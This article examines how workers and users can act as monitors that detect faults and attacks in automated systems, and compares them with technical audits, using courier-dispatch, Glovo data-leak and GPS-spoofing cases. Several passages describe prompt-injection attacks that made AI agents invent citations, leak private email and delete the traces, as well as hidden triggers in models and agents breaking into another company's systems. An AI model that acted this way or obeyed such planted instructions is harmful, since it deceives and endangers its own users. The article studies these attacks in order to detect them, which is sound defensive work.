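# Workers and community members as monitors of AI systems: what they can detect, how to train them, and how they compare with technical audits

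## What it means to use affected people as monitors

In participatory monitoring, people who use an automated system or are affected by it observe it in an organised, continuing way. These monitors are workers, users or community members rather than professional auditors. Couriers, office clerks, patients and benefit claimants all see parts of a system's behaviour that its owner may never look at. A monitoring scheme gives them somewhere to report what they see and makes someone else responsible for finding out whether anything is wrong.

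A bicycle courier's app normally sends her along the river road, but one afternoon it sends her two kilometres out of her way through an industrial estate. There may be a jam on the river road, a map update may have marked an open bridge as closed, or the company may have brought in an unannounced rule about which streets couriers use. Someone may also be feeding the app false traffic data to steer parcels past a spot where they are easy to steal. She can't tell from the route which of these is the cause, so she can report only that it isn't the usual route.

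She has noticed an anomaly, something that does not fit the system's usual behaviour. An anomaly may or may not be a sign of a fault, which is any departure from how the system should work. If there really is a jam, there is no fault. The bridge error is a failure, meaning a fault that nobody intended. The false traffic data is an attack, a fault that someone causes on purpose, often while trying to hide it. The company rule is harder to classify. If management wanted couriers on the industrial estate, the system is working as its owner wants, even if the courier has good reasons to object. If the detour is an unintended side effect of a badly designed rule, it is a failure.

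She does not have to decide which of these it is, and it would be unwise to ask her to. In *Doing cybersecurity at home*, Vasalou, Benton and colleagues (2025) staged attacks on the AI component of smart heating in ten British households. They cite earlier research in which users of such devices struggled to tell a system error from an attack. A scheme that accepts only reports of attacks would lose many reports from people who noticed a problem but didn't know its cause.

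The courier's detour is a case of unexpected routing, in which a vehicle, task, request or case goes somewhere the system's ordinary rules would not send it. Who can notice this depends a good deal on what is being routed. A driver who knows the town can spot a detour fairly easily, but a rerouted computer request is much harder to detect. A clerk who types a question into an AI assistant may get an answer from a different server or a weaker model than the one her employer pays for, and she could notice only that the answers have become slower or worse. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists hidden model routing among the things that make an AI system's behaviour hard to reproduce, even for investigators. If a housing claim that should go to the local benefits office goes to the fraud unit instead, the claimant may learn of it weeks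 later from a letter, with no second claim to compare it with. A caseworker in the fraud unit who opens forty files a day might spot the misplaced claim at once.

### Where the idea comes from

Security researchers long treated users mainly as a weakness. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor advised designers to keep humans out of security tasks whenever possible, because people often fail at them, and to support people well where no affordable alternative exists.

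A human sensor is a person whose observations of a system are collected as a signal that something may be wrong with it. Heartfield and Loukas (2016), in *Predicting the performance of users as human sensors of security threats*, observed that people already served as sensors for road traffic anomalies, noise and neighbourhood crime, but that almost nobody had tried using them to detect computer attacks. The one example they knew of was a 2015 proposal for staff to report phishing emails. To test how reliable human sensors are, they showed 4,457 people eight screenshots from social media, four of attacks and four of normal use, and asked them to identify the attacks. They also looked for traits that predict who does this well, such as familiarity with the platform.

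Their closing pages discuss a case more like the courier's. They suggested that the human operator of a semi-autonomous vehicle is likely to be the first to observe the physical effect when an attacker injects false commands, but their experiment did not test this conjecture.

Heartfield's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Utilising the concept of human-as-a-security-sensor for detecting semantic social engineering attacks*, used the name "human-as-a-security-sensor" for the idea and described a prototype reporting program built around it. In *Detecting semantic social engineering attacks with the weakest link*, Heartfield and Loukas (2018) proposed a formal definition and tested a revised version of the program, which 26 people ran on their own computers. Heartfield and Loukas argue that some attacks work by deceiving the user and exploit no technical flaw, so they leave few technical traces for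 a program to analyse. A person can may catch what the software misses because they take in how a message looks, how it behaves and whether it makes sense in context, on any platform. The aim is to supplement technical defences rather than replace them.

The argument works well for deception but doesn't automatically apply to routing. A hijacked route may leave plenty of traces in the company's logs but almost none that a courier could see, in which case automated detection could work better than human sensors. Other researchers have nevertheless widened the concept. In *Human-as-a-security-sensor for harvesting threat intelligence*, Vielberth, Menges and Pernul (2019) treat employees as a source of context on incidents that a company has already detected, as well as a source of new ones. In *Cyber Hygiene in AI-enabled domestic life*, Loukas (2023) asked whether the concept still applies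 once an AI engine controls physical devices. The heating study by Vasalou and colleagues, which he co-authored, was one attempt to find out.

The other line of research began with people whom nobody had asked to look for problems. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave that name to the ways ordinary users detect, understand and question problematic machine behaviour while using a system. It collects 15 cases and mostly describes social harms, such as racial or gender bias. In one case, users found that typing a racist slur into Google Maps led to the White House and to Howard University, a historically Black institution.

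A well-documented audit by users began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a wide picture of himself and a Black colleague and the automatic preview showed only him. He swapped the two sides and got the same result. Other users then tried their own pictures. When someone suggested that the program might be choosing a politician for his red tie rather than his face, others swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed the same man. Twitter, which had said it tested the software for bias before using it, later committed to changing how it cropped images.

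From these cases, Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single instance can reveal, as when Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas", from faults that only show up in a comparison across many instances. An app that directs a cyclist onto a motorway is wrong the first time, but a two-kilometre detour is hard to judge until someone compares it with other couriers' routes on the same day.

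Companies have tried arrangements that fall between spontaneous everyday auditing and organised participatory monitoring. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing their AI products. They describe a range from narrow tasks set by the developer to users deciding for themselves what to examine. A scheme for couriers could fall anywhere on that range. The more tightly the company specifies what to look for, the more likely monitors are to share its blind spots, which was also a worry among the practitioners.

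### Oversight, consultation and audit

Monitoring differs from the oversight of single decisions, a role that some laws prescribe, in which an operator checks what the system proposes and can overrule it. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores families for risk when someone calls its child welfare hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an independent analysis in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which the county screened cases in for investigation. Workers who weighed each case as a whole reduced the disparity to 9%. This was oversight, because each worker was correcting individual cases. For the same workers to act as monitors, someone would have to collect their corrections and examine what the pattern implies about the tool.

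In a consultation, people say what they want or fear from a system, often before it exists, whereas monitors report what it did. Consultation goes back at least to the Scandinavian "workplace democracy" of the 1970s and 80s, which Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe as structured dialogue meant to give workers more control over wages and tasks. They also warn of "participation-washing", where an organisation uses weak or token involvement to justify decisions it has already made. Allegheny County may be an example. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the concerns that researchers documented among affected families do not appear in any official document as a design input, even as one the county considered and rejected.

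Consultation also tends to miss people who never use the system. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of respondents reported that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. A monitoring scheme that recruits through the app would miss them too, including the residents of the industrial estate, who don't have the app but now have couriers riding past all day.

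A technical audit is a planned test of a system by specialists, using its outputs, logs, data, code or model. It has a scope and an end date, while monitoring goes on for as long as people use the system. An audit can therefore miss problems outside its scope. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", because nobody on the team had thought to check for this. Monitors, however, see only what reaches them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that no single actor sees the whole of a complex AI system. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while users meet behaviour that may never come up in controlled tests. The main duty to monitor usually falls on the companies that develop or deploy a system,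 as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes, but effective monitoring also needs what users and outside researchers can contribute.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well monitors detect faults. The hit rate is the share of real faults that they notice and report. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free periods or cases in which they report a fault. The invented counts below cover 1,000 courier shifts, 20 of which contained a routing fault.

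| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier reports a fault | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Courier reports nothing | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Neither rate means much alone. A courier who reports a fault on every shift has a hit rate of 100%, but her reports are useless because her false-alarm rate is also 100%. Never reporting a fault would give her a false-alarm rate of 0%, but she would be just as useless as a monitor.

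The two figures together still don't show how common faults are. In the table, only 14 of the 63 reports, about 22%, point to a real fault, so whoever investigates will mostly find nothing. If faults occurred on 200 of the 1,000 shifts, the same couriers, no better at spotting faults, would look far more reliable because they would file 140 correct reports and 40 false ones, making 78% of their reports correct.

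The bottom row is also hard to fill in. To know that couriers missed six faults, someone must know about faults that nobody reported. Organisers can introduce harmless faults on purpose, called seeded faults, and measure whether monitors notice them. Misses could also be counted in the 2016 screenshot test, since the researchers knew the right answer for all eight pictures. A hit rate can't be calculated from collections of real cases like the 15 that Shen and colleagues found through news and social media, because they include only cases that somebody noticed.

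Public attention doesn't show whether a report was right. From about 2011, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that declined to buy advertising. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded, and nobody ever proved the bias. Users of Booking.com noticed that a hotel still scored 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark on every question. A researcher confirmed this with a formal audit. Hardly anyone heard about it, although the company later lowered the minimum score to 1.

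Hit rates and false-alarm rates can describe a single person or a group. Under pooled detection, a group detects a fault when at least a set number of its members report it. Heartfield and Loukas set that number at one in their 2018 trial, which makes both rates as high as possible.

### What a technical auditor can see

Technical audits differ most in what the auditor can get at. The table applies the usual division to the courier's detour.

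| What the auditor can see | What the audit might involve | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Placing test orders from dummy accounts and comparing the routes | Why the app chose a route, and whether the software has changed since |
| Logs and data | Checking dispatch records, settings and incoming traffic data for that afternoon | What happened inside a model that an outside supplier provides |
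| Code and model ("white-box") | Reading the routing program, inspecting the model and its training data | Much less, though the cause may still be hard to explain to a court |

Papers use these labels differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the middle row, where the investigator has logs and deployment records but cannot look inside the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the same word means limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. Asking an auditor exactly what they saw is safer than relying on the label.

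Most outside evaluators of AI models have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). How much this matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model, number of queries and computing capacity. More queries and computing capacity helped more than access to the model's internals when the auditor was estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The audited models were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results can guide what kind of access to ask for but don't show how a real audit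 of a dispatch system would go.

The company under audit often decides how much the auditor sees. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

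## Deciding which faults people could notice

The organiser of a monitoring scheme starts by listing the ways the system could go wrong, then asks who outside the technical team, if anyone, could notice each fault. A courier can't report a fault that changes nothing she can see, and a company that relies on her to report it will mistake her silence for evidence that the fault is absent.

One way to list the possible faults is to follow a single job through the system. The system takes in data such as the courier's location and the traffic. It assigns and prices the job by rules, often with a model trained on earlier jobs, and then sends some of the data outside the company. At each step, the organiser asks what could break and what someone might gain by tampering with it. Engineers shouldn't write the list alone. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum point out in *Community-led AI Audits* that long-time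 users may know a system's bugs and quirks better than an auditor does.

### Four conditions

A person is likely to notice a fault and recognise it as one only if four things are true:

1. The fault changes something that the person perceives.
2. The person knows, independently of the system, what should have happened.
3. The change is larger than the variation the person is used to.
4. No innocent explanation comes to mind first.

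This is a planning checklist, and a fault that meets all four conditions can still go unreported.

People can notice a fault only if it changes something they can perceive. If an intruder copies couriers' home addresses from the dispatch system, the app works as before and couriers have nothing to report. If the intruder swaps delivery addresses instead, couriers arrive at houses where nobody ordered food. Vasalou and colleagues used only attacks with perceptible effects in their heating study, so its results don't carry over to attacks people can't perceive. Screen design also matters, because an app that shows only a weekly total hides a pay error that would stand out in a list of individual jobs.

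**Independent knowledge.** A courier can check the location her app shows against a street sign, but she has nothing similar to check many of its other outputs against. Foodinho, which runs the delivery company Glovo's business in Italy, gave its riders an "excellence score" from 0 to 5 that determined who could choose shifts first. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, describes the calculation. The company combined four measures of a rider's last 28 days of work, after rescaling each one against all the riders in the same city. If the lowest value in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, the company stretched that range to 0 to 5.

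Assuming an even stretch, a rider with a value of 4.6 would score (4.6 − 4) ÷ (5 − 4) × 5 = 3.0. If the weakest riders then left and the lowest value rose to 4.4, her unchanged 4.6 would score (4.6 − 4.4) ÷ (5 − 4.4) × 5, or about 1.7. She would see the drop, but she couldn't tell whether it was an error without knowing the other riders' values.

Similarly, a fault that has been present since launch doesn't look like an anomaly to people who have never seen the system work properly. If a dispatch model learned from false records before its launch, for example, its odd assignments are the only ones the couriers know.

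People are unlikely to notice a fault unless its effect is larger than the variation they can't explain. For example, a courier's pay per job changes with distance, time of day and bonuses. If hers usually falls between €3 and €7, and someone alters the formula so that a €4.90 job pays €4.70, she is unlikely to notice the missing 20 cents. Publishing the formula would leave less variation unexplained. If she knows that the company pays, say, €2.50 per job plus €0.80 per kilometre, she can work out that a three-kilometre job should pay €4.90 and catch the error the first time. Attackers can try to avoid detection by keeping each change small.

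People may not recognise a fault if it has an innocent explanation. In *Human Detection of Attacks Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hewlett (2020) studied whether people notice attacks on home devices and on a small model of a water plant. Participants often noticed that something was wrong but frequently blamed a technical error or failure. A courier who waits a long time for a job could also find many innocent explanations. Glovo's system considered distance, vehicle, the cash a rider was carrying and the rider's phone battery level when it assigned an order. The company's website also told riders that the algorithm might need time to find them another order after they turned one down.

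This condition matters less in a scheme that collects reports of anomalies, because a courier can report the wait even if she blames her phone for it.

### A dispatch system, fault by fault

The table applies the four conditions to a delivery-dispatch system. Two of its entries concern the model that assigns jobs. Corrupted training data are false or altered records in the data the model learns from, such as thousands of invented trips that make one district look slow. A hidden trigger is a response someone has built into the software or the model that stays inactive until a particular input arrives, such as an order from a certain address.

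| Fault | Visible sign | Who would see it | Likely innocent explanation | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified location | The map shows the courier on another street, or offers jobs far away | The courier, or a customer or restaurant following the map | Poor satellite signal | For small shifts, software that compares the position with the phone's other sensors |
| Changed pay formula | A familiar trip pays less | A courier who knows the formula | A shorter distance, a quieter hour, the end of a bonus | Recalculation of every payment from the agreed formula |
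| Jobs withheld from one group | Longer waits, at most | Nobody, from their own jobs alone | A slow evening | Comparison of job offers between groups |
| Secret data sharing | None | Nobody | None needed | Analysis of the app's code and internet traffic |
| Corrupted training data | Odd routes or assignments, if the effect is large | Couriers who know the district | An outdated map | Checks on where the data came from, and tests on cases with known answers |
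| Hidden trigger that has not yet fired | None | Nobody | None needed | Inspection of the code, model and training data, though it may miss the trigger |
| Identity check that wrongly records a failure | A blocked account or booking calendar | The courier | A bad photo | Comparison of failed checks with app crashes |

Restaurant staff are sometimes better placed than couriers to notice a fault. If someone falsifies a courier's position so that she seems to be waiting at a restaurant, the cook can see that nobody is at the door, while the courier, miles away, may see nothing unusual.

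Suppose invented trips in the training data make a district look slow, so a routing system keeps sending couriers around an empty road. Couriers who know the district might notice the detour, but someone with access to the data would have to trace it back to the invented trips. If the detour adds only a minute, couriers won't be able to tell it from the normal variation in trip times.

A system with a hidden trigger behaves as it would without one until the trigger fires. Before then, neither couriers nor an auditor placing test orders can detect it, unless one of the test orders contains the trigger. Once it fires, the effect may be visible. For example, an order from the chosen address might go to the attacker's accomplice, but the courier who would otherwise have received that order can't know it was diverted.

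The wrongly failed identity check comes from Foodinho, whose riders had to take selfies for a face-recognition program. Bugs in the app sometimes closed the process midway, and the company's system recorded these attempts as failures, which could lead to unjustified blocks. Foodinho stopped the checks in July 2022 and began testing them again in February 2023 on about 3% of its active riders. Riders are well placed to notice this failure because they know when they have been blocked and may also know that the app closed by itself, though they might first suspect the lighting.

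Company records should be a better way to detect blocks in general, but only if someone searches them properly. Foodinho gave the authority an expert report meant to show that people, rather than software, decided to deactivate accounts. The authority found that the report's query had selected only records with an operator's email address, so the sample left out any account the system had closed on its own.

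### Differences between groups

A courier who waits 25 minutes for an order doesn't know how long other couriers waited. If the system withholds jobs from women, or from riders who joined a strike, each of them sees only a slow evening. Couriers who compare waiting times may begin to suspect unequal treatment, but a few waits prove little, and the number of records they would need depends on the size of the difference between groups.

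In November 2023, for example, the labour court in Palermo ruled that three of the excellence score's four criteria were discriminatory: how many orders a rider delivered, how much they worked at times of high demand, and how often they missed a booked shift. In Florence, these three made up 67% of the score. The times of high demand were generally three hours around dinner on Saturday and three on Sunday. A rider who never works on Saturday evenings may know that this costs her points, but she can't tell from her own score whether riders of her religion, say, rank lower as a group.

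Knowing the rules can also help people notice a difference between groups. In June 2023 the same court had ordered Glovo to disclose how its algorithm allocates tasks, according to Valmassoi's introduction to an interview with an official of the union that took legal action. Anyone who learns that a score rewards weekend dinner shifts can ask, before collecting any records, who is unable to work them.

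The company is usually best placed to make the comparison, since it has everyone's records. According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), Italy's data protection authority told Foodinho to verify that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. Workers may not want to leave the comparison to their employer. The digital-rights organisation EFF says the European Trade Union Confederation advises unions to learn to analyse the logs of such systems themselves.

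### Data leaks and the Glovo courier app

A data leak can occur without changing the service at all. Researchers found one in Glovo's courier app, but only after a rider who had taken part in a strike found their account gone the next day. The company blamed an unspecified technical error. When the rider's lawyer requested the personal data it held, the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration details.

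*Reverse engineering per le masse* (Priori, 2024) describes how a group of researchers, now known as Reversing.Works, investigated the case. They couldn't study the app's traffic from a deleted account or recreate the rider's circumstances, so they examined what data the app collected and where it sent that data. A volunteer shared a working courier account, and the researchers left the app running untouched for 48 hours on a clean Android device they controlled.

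They read the app's code to see which components from other companies it contained. They used a program to decrypt and display its internet traffic. They also inserted their own code into the running app to record every time it read the device's location.

The log showed the app reading the device's coordinates in Bologna at 1:58 in the morning on 28 July 2021, during a test in which the volunteer was not working a shift. The traffic showed the app sending coordinates to Braze, which Glovo used to message riders. In September 2022 the researchers found that they couldn't read the data going to another company, mParticle, because mParticle's component rejected their decryption certificate. They disabled that check and found coordinates in that data too. A further analysis in July 2023 gave similar results. Neither company appeared in Glovo's privacy policy, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Food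 delivery service Glovo*.

The authority received a report about the app on 7 July 2023 and inspected Foodinho later that month. It concluded that the app had systematically sent riders' locations to Google Maps and Braze outside working hours, without the riders' knowledge. Until 22 August 2023, the app did this even when it was not active.

Foodinho didn't know about some of this. While preparing answers for the inspectors, its technical staff discovered that a setting that sent precise locations to Braze had been permanently switched on. They also found leftover code from a Google analytics product that the company no longer used, which might still have been sending rider IDs and city codes. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* suggests that the company had probably never analysed the app's traffic before investigators asked about it. Other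 app developers may also expose their users by accident if they don't check their settings, since EFF found advertising components that share location by default.

Foodinho argued that it had only made the data available to suppliers under contract. The authority replied that a company that builds other firms' code into its app must check what that code sends. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, but the decision also covered face recognition, automated decisions and several other violations, so the fine does not measure how serious the leak was.

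The researchers also found a rating of 4.5 in the app's traffic that matched none of the scores visible to riders. They couldn't determine its purpose and called it a "hidden rating". Foodinho told the inspectors that the rating was left over from an older version of the app and that every rider had the same 4.5. When the inspectors queried the system, it returned 4.5. They also saw a table of ratings based on customer feedback, which the company said it did not use in Italy. Traffic analysis can show that an app sends a number, but finding out how the company uses it requires access to the company's systems.

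Such an analysis is also expensive and quickly goes out of date. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* lists a grant of €44,500 for the case. The authority had rejected an informal warning in 2022 because the data were too old, and the researchers had to produce new evidence. Priori notes that a new version of the app comes out about once a week.

A rider who looked could have found some hints. The permissions Priori lists include background location access. Public scans also show which tracking components an app contains. Exodus Privacy's *Rider* (2022), a scan of the courier app of Glovo's competitor Deliveroo, found Braze and two Google components, and Priori links to a similar page for Glovo. But a list of components doesn't show what they send, or when. Even the revised privacy notice that Foodinho gave the authority in February 2024 mentioned only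 broad types of supplier, without specifying which data they received.

Asking the company about the deleted account had already failed, and the European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research found that platform workers in every country it studied had trouble exercising their data rights. Riders had grounds for suspicion, but nothing in their daily work could have shown them the leak. The deleted account was an anomaly, but it suggested punishment for striking, and the traffic analysis could not confirm or rule this out.

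### When to leave a fault out

Monitors should not be responsible for a fault if nobody who encounters it in ordinary use could notice a change and tell from their own experience that something might be wrong. Before excluding a fault, the organiser should check whether a simple measure would make it visible, such as publishing the pay formula or listing every job on the payslip. If not, a named specialist needs to check for it, with the necessary access and a set date.

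People can see some faults but easily mistake them for temporary problems. The company can still ask people to watch for these faults, but it should expect monitors to miss many of them and should have another way to detect any that could do serious harm.

Under this rule, couriers using the dispatch system watch for the larger location errors, failed identity checks, odd routes (whatever their cause) and, once they know the pay formula, wrong pay. Specialists check for secret data sharing, inactive triggers and differences between groups, although couriers may supply the records for the group comparison. If a courier reports something outside the couriers' list, someone should still look into it. But the company can't treat a lack of courier reports as evidence that no data is leaking.

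## Estimating how often untrained people notice an attack

Couriers won't report every fault they could notice, so an organiser needs a rough estimate of the share they will catch before she decides how many monitors to recruit or how far to rely on them. The most similar experiments tested drivers following a navigation app, people working with AI assistants, and operators of simulated drones. Drivers and AI users who had little reason to expect an attack missed more than nine in ten attacks. Drone operators, who got an alert each time and had to check it, recognised 78% of the real attacks.

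### Drivers on a false route

*All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers notice when someone feeds their navigation app a false location. A crude attack is easy to notice because the app soon tells the driver to turn left where there is no left turn. The researchers wrote a program to avoid such mismatches.

Suppose the app places a driver a few streets from where she really is. It plans a route from the false position and directs her to go straight for 300 metres, turn right and then turn left. If the real road ahead also has a right turn after about 300 metres, followed by a left, she can follow every instruction and still end up in the wrong part of town. The program searched for false positions that produced such matches, comparing the turns and the distances between them. In tests on records of real taxi trips, the researchers kept the false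 position within 400 metres of the true one, because satellite navigation often drifts that far in ordinary driving.

The 40 people in the experiment, half of them in the United States and half in China, thought they were testing driving software. They played a truck-driving game that showed the streets of Budapest, a city they didn't know, in detail, and followed Google Maps on a phone to deliver packages to an address there. The correct route used only local roads, so the researchers included a motorway in the false route to give participants a clear discrepancy to notice. Each person drove up to four times, stopping early if they recognised the attack. The first drive was on a rainy night, followed by a clear night, a rainy day and a clear day, so the attack should have become easier to recognise.

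Thirty-eight of the 40 participants reached the wrong destination on all four drives. One American participant recognised the attack on his second drive. He was on a motorway with a petrol station to his right, while the app showed a local road with no petrol station, and when he checked the street signs, the names didn't match the app either. A Chinese participant recognised it on his first drive because he was on a motorway and the app showed a local road.

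The other participants could have seen the same clues, and the app even read the street names aloud. But when the researchers asked the American participants what they rely on while driving, only 6 chose text such as street names, compared with 13 who chose voice instructions and 11 who chose arrows and road shapes. Nobody recognised the attack in daylight, when the signs were easiest to read, possibly because participants were used to the false route by the third drive.

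Two detections among 40 people is a hit rate of 5%, but a figure based on so few detections is uncertain. If each person has the same chance *p* of recognising the attack, the chance of two or fewer detections is

(1 − p)⁴⁰ + 40p(1 − p)³⁹ + 780p²(1 − p)³⁸

The chance of two or fewer detections falls to 2.5% when *p*, the true hit rate, is 16.9%, so a higher rate would rarely produce so few. The chance of two or more is about 2.5% when *p* is 0.6%. The exact 95% confidence interval for *p* is therefore 0.6% to 16.9%. This interval accounts for chance variation but not for the differences between a simulator and a real street.

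The 5% is also a share of people, most of whom had four chances to notice an attack. The rate per drive was 1.3% (2 detections in 155 drives). The lower figure is the better starting point for an organiser estimating how many affected shifts will lead to a report.

Couriers who know their town would probably notice the attack more often. Zeng and colleagues designed it for people in unfamiliar places, where drivers depend on navigation most. American participants rated how often they use navigation, on a scale from 1 to 10, at 7.85 in unfamiliar areas and 4.55 in familiar ones, and the gap was wider in China. A detection rate of 5% may therefore be about right for a courier's first week but too low for someone who has worked the same district for years, though the experiment didn't test this.

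Other limits are harder to adjust for. Participants steered with a keyboard and mouse, and one said that in a game you aren't afraid of red lights or crashing. The Hungarian street names may have been hard for them to follow. Half had a background in computer science, and the researchers argue that the general public would do worse, but they didn't compare people with and without that background. They also tested only one route. A better-hidden attack would avoid the switch from local road to motorway, which helped both people who recognised this one.

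### Used to malfunctions

Nearly every driver did notice that, as the attack began, the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds and then its displayed position jumped. The drivers kept going and followed the instructions again once the signal returned. Interviewed afterwards, 95% said that satellite navigation had failed them before, by losing the signal or showing them in the wrong place. One had had a car accident because of a poor signal. Only eight of the 40 could explain correctly how someone might falsify a location.

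The drivers noticed an anomaly but explained it innocently, like Hewlett's participants, who often attributed attacks to technical failure. Zeng and colleagues conclude that earlier malfunctions had made people more tolerant of odd behaviour. That's plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because almost everyone had experienced such malfunctions, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.

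If habituation is the cause, asking people to look harder won't help much, since they had already seen the sign. The organiser could instead ask couriers to report every lost signal, whatever they think caused it. That would catch nearly every attack of this kind, but tunnels and tall buildings also block the signal, so most reports would be false alarms. Asking for a combination of signs, such as a lost signal followed by an unfamiliar route, should produce fewer reports but would miss some attacks. The experiment can't show which request works better, because its drivers faced the attack on every test drive and so no false-alarm rate could be measured.

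### AI agents turned against their users

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for people, such as searching the web or answering email. If an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, the agent may follow them and give its user a false result. The researchers recruited 303 people online and had each complete three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, with an agent that an attack had already compromised.

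The paper reports two hit rates, 8.6% in the abstract and 2.7% in the introduction. Both come from the group that saw only a general notice about risks at the start. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, 8.6% of that group answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could also describe correctly how the attack worked. The paper sometimes calls the lower figure a perception rate too, so the two are easy to confuse.

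For a monitoring scheme, 8.6% is the more relevant figure, because monitors only have to report an anomaly, not explain it. But it may be too high, because the researchers asked everyone directly, and a person who answers "unsure" on a questionnaire might never have reported anything on her own.

The 8.6% also seems to be a share of tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of participants. The rates for individual tasks cluster around it, and it doesn't give a whole number of people for either size the paper gives for this group. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. This higher figure would make sense if participants were counted after noticing an attack in one of three tasks, and if the count includes the groups that saw stronger warnings.

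One of those groups saw a general reminder beside every reply from the agent. The other group got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The table compares the reminder with the alert on four tasks.

| Task | What was wrong | Noticed something, general notice | Noticed something, alert |
|---|---|---|---|
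| Writing cover letters | "University" appeared as "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from the web | The agent had stopped searching and invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | One company's price was $10 too high | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | The agent sent private information to an attacker and deleted the messages | 9.3% | 15% |

The German word was visible in the cover letter, but only about one person in 16 noticed something odd without an alert. Slightly more people said they had noticed something odd, or were unsure, in the email attack, even though it deleted its own traces. Some of those answers may have reflected general unease or an unrelated quirk of the agent. The study had no tasks with an honest agent for comparison, so it can't show how many people would have given the same answers when nothing was wrong.

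Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5. The attack made the agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. Participants noticed something in 7.3% of cases, although they could have checked the score against the patient's questionnaire.

### What warnings changed

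Across all tasks, 8.6% of participants noticed something with the general notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 24% of the general-notice group had seen the notice. The share who could describe the attack correctly also rose, from 2.7% with the general notice to what appears to be 17.2% with the alert, so the alert helped people recognize the attack and didn't just make them more likely to say they had noticed something.

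The alert helped most where checking was easy. Rereading a cover letter takes a minute, whereas checking a transport price means looking it up elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and leave them with something easy to check. However, the samples were small. According to the results tables, 60 people saw alerts, or about 20 for each task. On that basis, 40% is 8 people (confidence interval 19% to 64%) and 15% is 3 people (3% to 38%), so the intervals overlap considerably.

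The paper describes random assignment to three groups of about 100 participants each, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Readers can't calculate the margin of error properly without knowing which figures are right. It's also unclear whether all the participants were unprepared, because the published questionnaire for the cover-letter task ends by revealing the manipulation. The procedure places the questions after all three tasks, but anyone who answered them between tasks would have started the next one forewarned.

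An alert of this kind appears when the output is suspicious, so in practice some software would already have to suspect an attack, which is part of the monitor's job. Warnings can also reassure people who miss the attack. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but noticed nothing often said afterwards that they trusted such systems more, and several took the warnings as evidence that someone was looking after their safety.

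### Who noticed, and who didn't

Technical experts did no better than other people. In the group with the general notice, IT and coding professionals noticed something in 6.8% of cases and other users in 9.6%. None of the professionals noticed when the agent recommended a malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. In a task that involved judging a job candidate's code, the figures were 9.1% for professionals and 13.5% for others.

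Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that professionals judge the quality of the output but don't question how the agent produced it. The evidence for a paradox is weak. Even if every task counts as a separate observation, the overall gap of 2.8 percentage points is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. The evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. At the least, these results give an organiser no reason to prefer monitors with technical training.

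People who felt sure of their ability to spot problems also did no better than less confident people, noticing 8.0% of attacks compared with 8.9%. Those who reported low trust in the agent's work noticed 23.2%, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it. But participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered it.

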